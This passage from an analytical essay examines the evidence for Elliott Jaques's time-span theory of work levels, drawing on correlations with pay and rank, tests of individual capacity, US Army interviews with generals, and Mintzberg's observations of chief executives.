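Measuring a role's time span by its longest task can create a link between time span and breadth, even if the interviews are perfect. Someone who deals with many people and projects probably has more tasks than someone who deals with few. The longest of many tasks will usually be longer than the longest of a few, even if both people's tasks come from the same mixture of lengths. Laner and colleagues criticized the reliance on a single extreme value because it made the results unreliable. It can also bias the results toward longer time spans for broad roles, and a simple model gives the size of this bias.

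Suppose that task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one month, so that most tasks are short and long ones quickly become rare. If the lengths are independent, the expected length of the longest of *n* tasks, in months, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

To see why, imagine that all the tasks start together. With *n* tasks running, the first ends after 1/*n* of a month on average. In an exponential distribution, the time a task has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it will take. The next task therefore ends 1/(*n* − 1) of a month later on average, and so on until the last one, which takes another full month.

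The longest of five tasks would be expected to take 2.3 months, and the longest of fifty 4.5 months. A role with ten times as many tasks would therefore have about twice the time span, which is roughly the difference between one of Jaques's strata and the next. But its typical task would be no longer, and no single task would need to involve more people or resources.

This effect alone can't explain a rise from months to decades, because the sum grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds about 2.3 months. An expected longest task of one year would require about 90,000 tasks, and one of ten years would require a 52-digit number of tasks. Under these assumptions, typical tasks would also have to be longer at higher levels of the hierarchy, as Jaques believed they were.

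The result depends heavily on the exponential distribution, in which only about six tasks in a million last more than a year. Long tasks are much more common in a heavier-tailed distribution, such as a Pareto distribution in which the share of tasks longer than *t* is proportional to *t* to the power −1.5. If the mean is still one month, the shortest task takes about ten days and one task in 216 lasts more than a year. The expected length of the longest task grows roughly as *n* to the power 2/3.

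| Number of tasks | Expected longest task, exponential | Expected longest task, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 50 | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| 500 | 6.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 5,000 | 9.1 months | 22 years |

With the heavier tail, a few thousand tasks are enough to produce a time span of decades, even if a task's length is unrelated to its breadth. A few extremely long tasks raise these averages considerably. Among roles with fifty tasks, the longest task would average twelve months, but in half of those roles it would be under six. The power of 1.5 is also only an illustration. With a higher power, the longest task would grow more slowly as tasks were added.

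Laner and colleagues include delegated tasks among those whose progress a manager has to watch, so a chief executive might be responsible for five thousand tasks. It is less clear how many of them an analyst should list under the chief executive's own role, and the answer could change the time span a great deal.

To measure the size of the effect in practice, researchers would need the lengths of all the tasks in each role, but the shorter procedure is designed to find only the longest. With complete lists, they could compare median task lengths, or the longest tasks in equal-sized random samples from each role. If broader roles still had longer tasks, the number of tasks could not explain the difference.

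### Crossman's measure of resources

Crossman's span of resource deployment is the total value of the resources that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking whether the subordinate is using them well. It does not rely on one task. The idea goes back to Jaques's view, in a 1956 passage that BIOSS quotes, that poor judgment leads to "calculable loss". If poor judgment does lead to such loss, the resources at stake might express a role's responsibility in money.

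Forgetting a project changes this total less than it changes the time span. Suppose that running the plant uses $10,000 a day and the plant manager's superior checks the results after a year and a half, while the expansion projects use $200 a day and are checked after five years. Running the plant uses about $5.5 million before its check, and the projects use about $365,000 before theirs. Leaving out the projects would lower the total by only 6 percent, but it would shorten the time span by 70 percent.

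But because the measure multiplies time by breadth, researchers can't use it to test whether roles with longer time spans are broader. In the simplest case, the span of resource deployment *S* equals the resources used per day, *R*, times the number of days between checks, *T*. If *R* and *T* are independent and vary equally widely on a logarithmic scale, log *S* and log *T* still have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher could easily mistake that for strong evidence that people with longer tasks control more resources. Crossman's data could still be useful if the researcher recorded *R* and *T* separately.

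In 1969, Laner and colleagues did not consider the measure ready for practical use. They wrote that its validation might depend heavily on time span. This would make it even less suitable as an independent test, since the two measures could agree simply because both include the time before a check.

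## Statistical studies of rank, pay and promotion

Most statistical studies of time span compare it with rank or pay, which are much easier to record than a role's breadth. But higher rank brings both longer planning and more outside dealings, as *Leadership across levels* (2018) also describes, and pay also depends on skill, seniority and how scarce a specialist is. If better-paid roles have longer time spans, any of these could be the reason.

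Much of the research consists of doctoral theses. Craddock's *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (2014) lists their samples and results. Craddock openly supports the theory, though the bibliography includes some results that went against it. Nearly all the results are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two things rise together perfectly.

### Felt-fair pay

Jaques's own data cover 70 roles at Glacier, from hourly workers to a general manager. He first reported the correlation between time span and felt-fair pay in 1969, as 0.90, and it was 0.94 in the version George Krimpas published in 1975. By 1969 the theory had been in print for 13 years, and John Child had objected in a review of British management thought that the Glacier studies lacked "comprehensive statistical reporting".

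The 70 roles were the ones Jaques had happened to examine, not a random sample. Craddock also points out that Jaques worked at the firm for 17 years, long enough for employees to compare notes and get practice judging time spans and fair pay. Some of the agreement may therefore come from familiarity with his ideas.

Atchison, Richardson, Krimpas, Miller, Gould and Boals made the same comparison elsewhere.

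| Researcher | Roles | Correlation of time span with felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques | 70 at Glacier | 0.90 or 0.94 |
| Atchison | 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research sites | 0.90 |
| Richardson | 180 middle managers | 0.86 |
| Krimpas | 125 in ten British organizations | 0.84 |
| Miller | 40 academic librarians | 0.84 |
| Gould | 37 academic library jobs, four without a time span | 0.95 |
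| Boals | 55 public library jobs | 0.91 |

Craddock reports no measure of breadth in any of these studies. Richardson's sample is the largest and contains only middle managers, so its high correlation doesn't come from comparing laborers with directors. But the managers knew their own rank and salary when they said what pay would be fair. In Miller's study, felt-fair pay correlated 0.80 with actual pay. If a company pays by rank, and people start from their actual salary when they judge a fair one, felt-fair pay will follow rank whether or not anybody has a sense of time span.

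The results also depend on the method of analysis. Krimpas got 0.84 by fitting a curve. Cameron got 0.59 from largely the same data by fitting a straight line, but may have counted some roles twice. Theocarakis then reworked Krimpas's figures and got 0.97. Craddock's average of 0.89 for the group of studies includes both Krimpas and Theocarakis, so it counts the same roles twice, and it leaves out Cameron.

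Three of the seven samples in the table come from Jaques or researchers connected to him. Krimpas's comes from a thesis at Brunel University, where Jaques had founded the school of social science, and Miller had worked with Krimpas. The other four are harder to dismiss. Christian's *On Elliott Jaques's Detractors*, a supporter's reply to critics, quotes Craddock's "Enough already!" to researchers who keep repeating the comparison. There is also little reason to repeat it to learn about breadth, because another correlation with felt-fair pay would be no more informative on that question than the first.

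Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees and found that the amount of work predicted actual pay and that felt-fair pay stayed stable over three months. Craddock lists the study as another correlation between time span and felt-fair pay, of 0.86. According to Craddock's notes, however, that figure combines several predictors. Level of work accounted for 35 percent of the variation in felt-fair pay, which on its own corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The study also measured level of work with a questionnaire instead of the usual interview with the manager.

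*Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners in Finland and Latvia* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) reports that Hellriegel and French (1969) found Jaques's concepts hard to measure, and that this limited the use of his work. Most of the problems concerned time span, and the paper cites Bushe and Havlovic (1996) among the publications on them. The underlying question is whether the procedure has construct validity, meaning that it measures responsibility and not something else, such as the company's planning calendar. A high correlation with pay can't answer this, because a planning calendar could also correlate with pay.

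Carraher and Carraher did not measure time span. They asked 182 business owners in Finland and 210 in Latvia how their pay compared with what they deserved, and the answers correlated with satisfaction with pay at 0.76 and 0.73. This is unsurprising, because people who feel underpaid are unlikely to be satisfied with their pay. The owners also had no time span to measure, because they had no manager.

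### Rank

In a 1971 Berkeley thesis, Tarald Kvålseth found the highest pair of correlations in this literature, 0.93 between time span and the rank of a role and 0.96 between time span and actual pay. The sample was 29 roles in two workplaces, from hourly worker to supervisor. Craddock estimated that these roles belong to the bottom two strata, where no time span exceeds a year, so the results don't show whether the correlations hold at higher levels. Kvålseth concluded that time span already covered skill, experience and responsibility, but that resources were a separate factor. If that is right, two roles with the same time span can differ in the resources they use.

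In 1976, Itzhak Wirth, also at Berkeley, extended the research further up the hierarchy, studying 121 roles from first-line manager to chief executive in three transportation companies. The average correlation between time span and level was 0.95. Wirth had added resources to the measure of level, which Jaques regarded as a departure from the theory. This was the closest any of the rank studies came to measuring breadth, but combining resources and level in a single number makes it impossible to tell which of them correlates with time span.

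Hansen measured how well ordering by time span agreed with ordering by military rank in the Canadian forces. The coefficient was 0.96 at an air force base, 0.84 at an army base and 0.74 in three naval units, with roughly 95 to 130 people in each sample. Theocarakis found a correlation of 0.75 among 49 roles, from operators to division managers, which rose to 0.93 with time span on a logarithmic scale. The increase is consistent with Jaques's strata, whose boundaries roughly double from one level to the next.

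Kvålseth, Wirth and Hansen all worked at Berkeley, where Laner and colleagues had written their critical report, so the finding that time span rises with rank doesn't depend on Jaques's followers.

Paul Goodman reported the best-known contrary result in 1967. He measured how much 141 managers, from foreman to general manager, lived for the future rather than the present, and how far ahead they thought. The correlations with organizational level were only 0.10 and 0.20. Neither measure is the time span of a role, so Craddock is right that these low figures don't refute Jaques. When Goodman used Jaques's definition of level, the correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.91. He set these aside as "adjusted results" but, according to Craddock, dropped the negative conclusion in 1973.

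Craddock then includes the higher figures in an average correlation of 0.87 between time span and rank. This is inconsistent, because if Goodman didn't measure time span, neither the high nor the low correlations are evidence about the theory. And a correlation that changes from 0.20 to 0.91 when level is redefined isn't solid evidence either way.

### Comparisons within one level

Time span correlates much less strongly with felt-fair pay among roles at the same level. Cameron found a correlation of 0.32 for 185 employees below managerial level in eight British firms. Theocarakis found 0.38 for 46 roles in one of Krimpas's organizations, nearly all of them in Stratum I.

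Some of the fall is expected, because a correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a small part of the range. How much it should shrink depends on the scale. Suppose the correlation is 0.89 across Strata I to IV, roles are evenly spread, and felt-fair pay scatters equally around a straight line at every level. In calendar time, Stratum I covers a twentieth of the range from one day to five years, and the correlation within it would be about 0.10. On a logarithmic scale, it covers three-fifths of the range, and the correlation would be about 0.76. Cameron used logarithms and found a correlation less than half that size. Poor measurement may explain some of the gap, since time spans are measured least reliably in low-level jobs.

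Milkovich and Campbell (1972) tested a related claim, that people doing work at the same level put fair pay within 5 percent of the same figure. They surveyed 167 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, and found a standard deviation of 12.8 percent of average pay. If the answers followed a normal distribution, only about 30 percent were within Jaques's limits. Supporters reply that Milkovich and Campbell never measured time span and assumed that the same job title meant the same level of work. The objection is fair, but Craddock also reports that Evans thought the results were consistent with Jaques's pay scale in general and blamed the absurd precision of the 5 percent claim.

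Studies of schools have produced conflicting results. McGee (1984) found a correlation of only 0.31 between time span and felt-fair pay among 62 American school administrators. Craddock suggests that McGee misunderstood the definition, misapplied the procedure or studied an organization in chaos. Misunderstanding seems less likely because, as Craddock notes, McGee's adviser was connected with Jaques's institute at Brunel. Craddock contrasts McGee's result with a master's thesis and a 1996 pilot study by Allison and Morfitt, who, according to Carraher and Carraher, succeeded in measuring both time span and felt-fair pay in school systems. Those two measures don't show how many people, resources or outside parties the administrators dealt with.

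### Separating breadth from rank

Felt-fair pay correlates with the number of subordinates about as strongly as it does with time span. Mahoney (1979) asked two groups of students and a group of corporate pay administrators to judge fair pay. Their judgments correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with reporting level and at 0.85 to 0.98 with the number of subordinates. Kuethe and Levenson had earlier found a correlation of 0.90 with level in a laboratory experiment with 110 college students. So people can produce the orderly pattern that Jaques found at Glacier without holding the jobs themselves, perhaps from a general idea that bosses should earn more.

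Time span and breadth can also be strongly correlated because both are correlated with rank, even if neither affects the other. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.87 with rank, and the two are unrelated among people of the same rank. Their correlation across the whole organization will then be 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. If the company simply gave its senior staff both longer tasks and more people, a researcher who found this correlation might wrongly conclude that long tasks need many people.

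The rank studies still provide some evidence on whether time span and breadth go together at all. The two must be positively correlated overall if the squares of their correlations with rank add up to more than 1. Since time span has a correlation of 0.87 with rank, breadth would need one above about 0.49 in the same roles. The number of people under someone very probably meets that condition, but the number of outside contacts may not, as the salesclerks show. The statistics therefore support the first step of the inference for people, and perhaps for resources. They leave it open for outside parties and don't address the second step.

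A better test would compare roles of the same official grade, such as department head or colonel, rather than roles in the same Jaques stratum. Stratum III runs only from one year to two, so errors of 20 percent in either direction would leave little real variation to study. One team would get the time spans from managers. Another, without seeing those results, would count the people each role directs, the resources it uses per day, the kinds of knowledge it needs and the outside parties it depends on. The researchers would also have to record the number of tasks in each role, to allow for the bias from measuring only the longest task.

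If longer time spans went with more people or resources within a single grade, rank could not fully explain the link between time span and scope. If they didn't, the link would look like a result of how organizations decide what comes with a promotion. A study would need about 85 roles in a grade to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 there. Atchison's 108 scientists and engineers belonged to four civil service grades, an average of 27 per grade.

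### Tests of individual capacity

Jaques's own explanation is a single mental capacity, so testing it requires testing people instead of roles. In the most elaborate of these tests, which Ivanov describes, John Isaac and B. M. O'Connor gave the same problems to more than 500 people to find out whether performance varied smoothly or fell into separate groups. A smooth range of ability would normally give a distribution with a single peak, but they found several. They concluded that the peaks came from differences between the people and not from the particular problems.

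In another experiment, subjects learned to solve a problem at their own pace and then received information faster and faster until their performance collapsed. The points of collapse also formed separate groups. But the subjects came from secondary schools and universities, and mixing two populations of different average ability can produce two peaks even if ability varies smoothly within each. A problem that depends on a trick can also produce two peaks, because it separates people who find the trick from those who don't.

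These experiments tested how much fast-changing information a person can handle, which is close to one part of the proposed capacity, the ability to keep many factors in view. Nobody in them had to plan for months or years, so even if the groups are real, the experiments can't show that the people who handled more information also had longer horizons.

Stamp developed an interview called Career Path Appreciation from Jaques's theory. Stamp (1988) used it to assess lower and middle managers, then followed their careers for 4 to 13 years. The predictions correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 with how far the managers later advanced. These correlations are very high for an interview, and they are better evidence than rank measured at a single time because the assessment came years before the outcome.

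It is less clear what the interview measures. *Career Path Appreciation (CPA) Data Reduction and Analysis* (Lewis, 1993) describes its three parts. First, people pick the phrases most and least like the way they prefer to work from several sets, and explain their choices. Next, they try to discover the hidden rule for sorting a series of symbols. Finally, they go through their past jobs, including the time span of each, and describe how they see their future. The interviewer then uses the person's age to read a future level off a set of curves.

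Age and past jobs predict a good deal about how far someone will rise, without any theory of mental capacity. Someone who runs a department at 30 will probably rise further than someone who runs one at 50. A convincing test would show how much the phrases and symbols add to a forecast based on age and current position alone. Whether employers saw the assessments would also matter, because a company that promotes people for high scores will make the scores look accurate.

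Lewis tested the interview on 148 officers at the US Army War College. Lewis and T. O. Jacobs both scored 52 of them, and their scores correlated at 0.81. Jacobs had written on the theory with Jaques and represented the army on the contract, so he was not a neutral second judge, and he often scored officers right after interviewing them. Lewis worked from transcripts and notes, but knew roughly where the theory placed War College students and usually began by deciding whether an officer was at, above or below level IV. Fifty-eight percent of the officers scored within level IV.

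Lewis also had instructors' ratings of strategic thinking for 32 of the officers. Their correlations with the interview scores were 0.57 and 0.51, well below Stamp's figures. With so few officers, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. The ratings came from seminar discussions, where an officer can do well without having managed anything large or long-running.

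Two theses came closer to separating the parts of the supposed capacity. Mehltretter (1995) found a correlation of 0.85 between physicians' level of mental complexity and the size of their medical practices. Practice size measures breadth directly, but the thesis had no matching measure of horizon, and running a large practice may itself teach people to argue in more complex ways. Richards (1978) compared how long people were willing to bear a risk with the amount and kind of risk they would bear. The length of time better predicted success at work and in private life, although people who didn't reply may have skewed the result. If length and amount were two signs of one capacity, they should have predicted success about equally well.

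Craddock also cites five studies in which only about half of employees were in roles that matched their capability. In one of them, by Capelle, 23 percent were too capable for their role and 26 percent not capable enough. Supporters blame personnel departments for these mismatches. If about half of job holders are mismatched, and time span still follows rank as closely as Kvålseth, Wirth and Hansen found, then the pattern can't depend much on the minds of the people currently in the jobs. Companies must be building it into the roles, though they may once have designed those roles with a particular kind of person in mind.

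## Interviews with army commanders and generals

Few studies of rank and pay recorded how broad people's jobs were. In the 1980s, the US Army Research Institute asked senior officers how far ahead they worked and what their work required them to know, partly to find out whether stratified systems theory fitted the army. Harris and Lucas analyzed interviews from 1984 and 1985 with 8 four-star generals, who held the army's highest rank, and 33 three-star generals, such as corps commanders and deputy chiefs of staff. These generals held 41 of the army's 60 posts at these ranks.

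The interviews lasted from one hour to more than nine. Analysts sorted the transcribed answers into 72 categories and counted how many generals mentioned each requirement. Based on the theory, Harris and Lucas expected both three-star and four-star generals to work at least ten years ahead. They also expected four-star generals to look further ahead and further outside the army than three-star generals.

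### Horizon and breadth at the top two ranks

Half of the four-star generals described work extending past 20 years. Two gave 10 years and two gave five to eight. Among the three-star generals, 65.4 percent gave 10 years or more, and the overall average was just over 15 years. The three-star figures are slightly uncertain because Jacobs's published counts for the same 33 generals add up to 36.

| Described or named by the general | Four-star | Three-star |
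|---|---|---|
| Work extending past 20 years | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Need for multinational knowledge | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 20 of 33 (60.6%) |
| Need to understand the army's own systems | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Need to build consensus | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 29 of 33 (87.9%) |

In this table, horizon and knowledge of other countries rise with rank, but consensus building doesn't. Knowledge of the army's own systems falls slightly. Harris and Lucas had expected a fall like this because they thought the most senior generals would look outward.

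Interviews with eight four-star generals can't settle much, however, because each general accounts for 12.5 percentage points. If rank made no difference, a gap in multinational knowledge at least this large and in this direction would appear about 15 percent of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). For work extending past 20 years, the figure is about 5 percent, so the evidence that horizon rises with rank is somewhat better than the evidence that breadth does. Researchers would need about 40 generals of each rank to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 87.5 and 60.6 percent, but the army never had more than 15 four-star generals at once.

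Harris and Lucas also give figures of 75 and 54.5 percent for knowledge of joint commands, in which units from several services work together. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is the share of four-star generals who held joint posts and the second is the share of three-star generals who said that officers needed such knowledge.

Comparing the posts themselves is better because the figures cover every post, so the small number of interviews matters less. The researchers judged that the holders of 10 of the 13 four-star posts (77 percent) and 21 of the 47 three-star posts (45 percent) answered to more than one superior. Officially, only five four-star and three three-star officers did. The researchers added the rest because officers in joint and allied posts described informal second lines of reporting. The figures are good evidence that the army's highest posts involve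 more outside parties. But law and regulation define those posts, and the army could have attached joint responsibilities to high rank whether or not long tasks need them.

Breadth also varied among posts of the same rank. Harris and Lucas concede that a general who heads an allied organization needs far more international knowledge than one who only has to understand the army's place in the world. Three-star chiefs of staff concentrated on the current year, although a chief of staff presumably coordinates the work of an entire headquarters. Comparing generals of the same rank could have shown whether those with longer horizons also had broader jobs. The interviews contained the material for this, but the published results compare only one rank with another.

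An earlier study had found a case where the broader organization had the shorter plans. In 1982, Jaques interviewed 32 generals and admirals in the office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which works across all the services. According to Jacobs, Jaques looked for a strategic outlook of 20 years or more and did not find one. The office's longest plans didn't seem to include the separate services' long-range plans for capital spending and research. Jaques regarded this as a fault that pushed everyone's work down to a lower level. He may have been right about what the office needed, but no interview could count against the theory if cases where horizon and breadth rise together are treated as support and cases where they don't are treated as organizational faults.

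Jaques also concluded that the officers' time spans showed breaks at 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. His measurements can't show a break at 20 years, because the 25 officers he measured had time spans of 2 to 15 years. He had interviewed no four-star generals in that office, and took the figure of more than 20 years for them from what other officers said about their work.

### What the interviewers asked

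Jaques and colleagues, who conducted the 1984–85 interviews themselves, also used the theory as the framework for the interview guide and their first analysis. They asked generals for their long-term goals, "including those of sufficient duration that you yourself may not complete them". This invites answers with longer time horizons than asking when a task is due. They also asked directly about joint operations and contacts in other services, so it isn't surprising that many generals discussed them. The guide had no direct question about knowledge of other countries, so the generals' comments on that subject are more informative.

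Jaques's usual procedure is to get the time span from the job holder's manager. In these interviews the generals described their own work, and nobody asked the defense secretary or the army chief of staff what they had assigned. Jacobs lists this change of method as one possible reason many generals had shorter time spans than the theory predicts. But the short time spans also suggest that the questions didn't simply lead the generals to the expected answers, since more of them would then have matched the theory.

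The coding of the answers also left room for judgment. When a three-star general said that officers needed to understand the army's joint mission, the analysts first classed the answer as looking outside the organization, then decided that the general was describing knowledge internal to the post. Harris and Lucas still counted answers about joint work as support for their prediction that senior generals look outward. They give no figures on how often two coders agreed. A coder who didn't know a general's rank or the theory's predictions might have drawn the line between inside and outside differently.

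### Five-year plans at every rank

Harris and Lucas found shorter horizons than they had expected, and thought the army's budget cycle was the reason. In a companion report on civilian executives, also called *Executive Leadership*, Markessini, Lucas and colleagues (1993) went back to the interviews with generals to test this idea. They averaged the planning periods the generals had mentioned, then averaged only the longest period each general had claimed to work with.

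| Group | Average planning period | Average of each person's longest period |
|---|---|---|
| One-star generals | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Two-star generals | 4.7 years | 8.6 years |
| Three-star generals | 6.6 years | 11.5 years |
| Four-star generals | 7.0 years | 19.0 years |
| Civilian executives | 8.5 years | 13.6 years |

The average planning period hardly rises with rank. In every group, five years was the most common answer or tied for most common, and the army's main budget plan also covers five years. A four-star general often planned over the same five years as a one-star general, despite commanding far more people and resources.

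Markessini and colleagues preferred the longest periods, which come closer to the theory than the averages do. This has some merit because time span also counts only the longest task. But they made the choice after the averages had disappointed them, and it favors people who talk more. Someone who speaks for nine hours has more chances to mention a distant date than someone who speaks for one. The tallying rules lengthen the periods further, because analysts recorded "5 to 10" years as 10 and "more than 20" as 25. The four-star figures also come from only five people.

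Even by this measure, one-star generals had longer horizons than two-star generals. The report suggests that the one-star group may have been unusual, and notes that three of its members were in posts that required long-range planning. Without those three, the one-star average falls from 11.2 to 9.4 years, still above the two-star average.

A more basic problem is that a plan can run further ahead than the planner's own tasks. Markessini and colleagues separated three lengths of time: how long a person's own work takes, how far ahead a plan runs, and how far ahead the person tries to picture the future. These averaged 4.5, 8.5 and 16.8 years for the civilian executives, though only five of the 27 gave a figure for the last. The group would fall in Stratum IV, V or VI of Jaques's table, depending on which length the researcher used. Markessini and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier interviews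 with generals had probably mixed these lengths. This may explain why Harris and Lucas got an average of more than 15 years, while the planning periods from the same interviews averaged about seven.

The generals' longest horizons probably include a good deal of picturing the future. Generals usually stayed in a post for two or three years, yet Harris and Lucas report that all eight four-star generals had goals extending past their own tenure. One three-star general said that decisions in the next budget would produce results in 2020, 35 years later, though preparing the budget took far less time. Jaques and colleagues found that generals struggled to attend to long-term work because they had so little time to make a mark "on my watch". A post can still have a 20-year goal while its holders change, but no single general works on that goal for 20 years before the result shows whether their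 judgment was good enough.

Civilians' time horizons may also depend on their terms of office. Their answers about their own work clustered at three years, which Markessini and colleagues describe as the usual term in a high government office.

These results partly support the explanation that organizations hand out deadlines along with budgets. The budget cycle explains why five years was such a common answer, but it can't explain why half of the four-star generals looked more than 20 years ahead, unless those answers were mostly visions rather than tasks.

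### A company commander's supply fund

The influence of the financial calendar is easier to see lower in the hierarchy. Worth and Brooks, a Coast Guard captain and an army lieutenant colonel, interviewed past and current army commanders at three levels and Coast Guard officers at comparable levels. The interviewer played a subordinate and narrowed down the commander's deadlines by successive approximation. Worth and Brooks call the work a pilot study and don't state how many people they interviewed.

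| Command | Range of longest tasks | Most common answer | Range in Jaques's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 months to 1 year | 3 months | 3 months to 1 year |
| Battalion | 1 to 5 years | 1 year | 1 to 2 years |
| Brigade | 1 to 5 years | 2 years | 2 to 5 years |

A brigade contains several battalions, and a battalion several companies, so the number of people under a commander rises with the time horizon. The most common answers also fit Jaques's levels, but each lies exactly on the lower boundary of its stratum, so a slightly shorter answer would move the post down a level. The longest time spans came from former commanders, who had trouble remembering details. No current battalion or brigade commander gave a time span of more than two years.

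The company commander's time span was three months because the commander managed the unit's supply fund, which ran by the quarter. The commander's other tasks all took two or three weeks. If the army had budgeted for supplies monthly, the time span would have fallen to about a month, which is in the lowest stratum. The commander would still have led the same soldiers and looked after the same equipment. Battalion commanders' longest tasks likewise followed annual directives on matters such as supply funds and training ammunition.

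The commanders cared more about tank gunnery, weapons qualification and physical fitness than about long tasks such as managing funds or building motor pools, which they saw as necessary evils. A company commander's responsibility for soldiers therefore shows up mainly in the short tasks, while the measured time span is based on a long housekeeping task.

Even the housekeeping tasks gave officers less discretion than their length suggests. Worth and Brooks report that the officers' superiors kept some of the authority over the longest tasks. Superiors also thought they had given subordinates longer time spans than the subordinates believed they had. Subordinates felt that their superiors gave them as much latitude as they could, but that outside limits determined what they did. For example, the army set maintenance standards centrally, and allocations of money, fuel and ammunition limited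 training. Some of these time spans may have been shorter, by the strict definition, than the figures in the table.

### Shorter horizons in combat

Jaques had said that war compresses time spans, and Worth and Brooks saw this begin in peacetime. Tasks closer to combat had shorter horizons. Their commanders managed funds and facilities over months or years while also preparing their units for combat that might start within hours or weeks.

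The time horizon shortens most for corps commanders. Jaques and colleagues put the horizon of these three-star generals at 12 to 15 years in peacetime, one and a half to two years when the corps had to be ready to fight, and perhaps weeks in combat. Judged by time alone, the post would drop from Stratum VI to Stratum III and then to Stratum I, the level of operators and clerks.

The breadth of the corps commander's task does not fall in the same way. The commander still leads the whole corps, and may also have allied troops who continue to answer to their own governments. Daily fuel and ammunition use presumably rises. So a task can involve many people, resources and outside parties without having a long horizon.

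An army exists mainly to fight, and the commanders in the pilot study saw their bases as temporary places to prepare for deployment. This counts against the view that combat is a temporary exception and that peacetime work determines what a general's job includes. If the army sets the size of a corps by what it needs in battle, the breadth of the general's post comes from work with a short horizon, and the long peacetime tasks are added to it.

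Jaques and colleagues also replied that some generals had told them even short-term operations require an understanding of long-term national purpose. That may well be true, but it makes long-range understanding useful for a broad task without making the task longer.

Combat shows only that broad tasks can be short. The inference from Jaques's hierarchies depends on the claim that long tasks have to be broad, which the evidence from combat doesn't settle. Specialists with few subordinates, such as weapons designers, would be a better test.

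### Bases and civilian executives

The army can also broaden a job without promoting anyone. Lucas and Markessini (1993), in *Senior Leadership in a Changing World Order*, studied 48 one-star and 26 two-star generals. Their work generally grew more complex with grade. But when a general who commanded a unit also had to run a military base, the job always became much more complex, sometimes out of proportion to the general's rank. Running a base presumably involves more resources and more kinds of knowledge. Comparing the time spans of unit commanders with and without a base would show whether running one gives generals longer tasks or only more of them.

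Markessini and colleagues describe the civilian executives they studied as having a narrower frame of reference than the generals in subject matter but a broader one in time. The 27 civilians were four political appointees and 23 career officials, in fields such as budgeting, law, personnel and research. They had longer average planning periods than generals of any rank, but only nine of them (33 percent) named multinational knowledge as a requirement, compared with 27 of the 41 three- and four-star generals. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

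The kind of work probably explains both differences. Most of the civilians supported a single service from inside the United States, and only three of the 27 answered to more than one superior. Career officials, whose horizons were long, also stayed in their jobs longer. According to Jaques and colleagues, one official might remain in a job while three or four generals came and went, which kept long projects going.

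In other respects the civilians' jobs were at least as broad as the generals'. Nineteen of the 27 civilians said they needed to understand how the army's systems fit together, compared with 17 of the 41 generals. Twenty-one needed to know how to work across the services, and 25 stressed consensus building, because they had less power to give orders than officers did and had to persuade people. The civilians' longer planning periods went with more knowledge of the organization but less knowledge of other countries. A single score for breadth would not show this difference.

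The civilian study is also the only one of these that compared horizon and breadth person by person. The twelve executives with horizons of more than ten years named far more of the other requirements and tasks than the remaining 15 did, and the two who looked more than 20 years ahead named every one. Formal rank can't easily explain this, because none of the four political appointees, who ranked highest, was among the twelve.

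This is the best evidence in the army studies that long horizons and breadth go together apart from rank, but it has weaknesses. One of the other requirements was the ability to envision the future, and the researchers credited people with it partly because they had mentioned long time frames. Where people worked also made a difference. Officials at army headquarters had longer horizons than those in subordinate organizations and did nearly all the policy work. Finally, someone who talks at length tends to mention more distant dates and more kinds of knowledge. The researchers had full transcripts, so they could have checked this by counting how much each person said.

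## Observation of managers and comparison of departments

The army interviews relied on officers' own accounts of their work, given in answer to questions shaped by Jaques's theory. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management researcher, instead followed managers and recorded what they did. *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970) describes the week he spent with each of five American chief executives, who ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a consumer goods manufacturer and a technology company. He recorded the length, participants and purpose of their meetings and calls, and developed his categories as he watched. The same research led to his 1973 book, *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

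### Short activities within long tasks

Forty-nine percent of the executives' activities took less than nine minutes, and only 10 percent took more than an hour. One 18-minute meeting between two people covered fifteen topics. *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive*, a thesis on six chief executives in New Zealand's public service, describes the same brevity and fragmentation in 1997. Rosemary Stewart had also found managers constantly interrupted. Her managers could work undisturbed for half an hour only nine times in four weeks, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?*

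In Jaques's theory, people in the most senior jobs have horizons of five years or more, so these findings seem to conflict with it. Part of the apparent conflict comes from counting activities instead of hours. Mintzberg's five executives carried out 547 activities in 202 hours, so the ones under nine minutes can't have taken more than about 40 hours, or a fifth of the time. Scheduled meetings averaged 68 minutes and took 120 hours.

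Separating activities from tasks resolves the rest of the difficulty. In a composite example that Mintzberg uses to explain his method, an executive phones a colleague about a deal for which the other side wants thirteen million. The executive tells the colleague to offer no more than ten but to be ready to settle for twelve. The call is an activity that takes about twelve minutes, but the negotiation is a task that could easily last for months.

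Suppose a chief executive works 62.5 hours a week and spends a tenth of that time on a five-year turnaround, in 20-minute conversations. That makes about 19 conversations a week and, with 48 working weeks a year, about 4,500 over the five years. An observer who stayed for a week would see about 19 of them and might not realize that they were all part of the turnaround.

In *The Manager's Job*, Mintzberg writes that he was more interested in the pace and nature of the work than in how issues unfold over the long term. He labeled 13 percent of the executives' conversation time as strategy, but he counted only conversations whose explicit purpose was strategy, and he notes that many other contacts involved it too, even some about scheduling. The figure therefore doesn't show how much time the executives spent on long tasks, and his observations neither confirm nor contradict Jaques's time spans.

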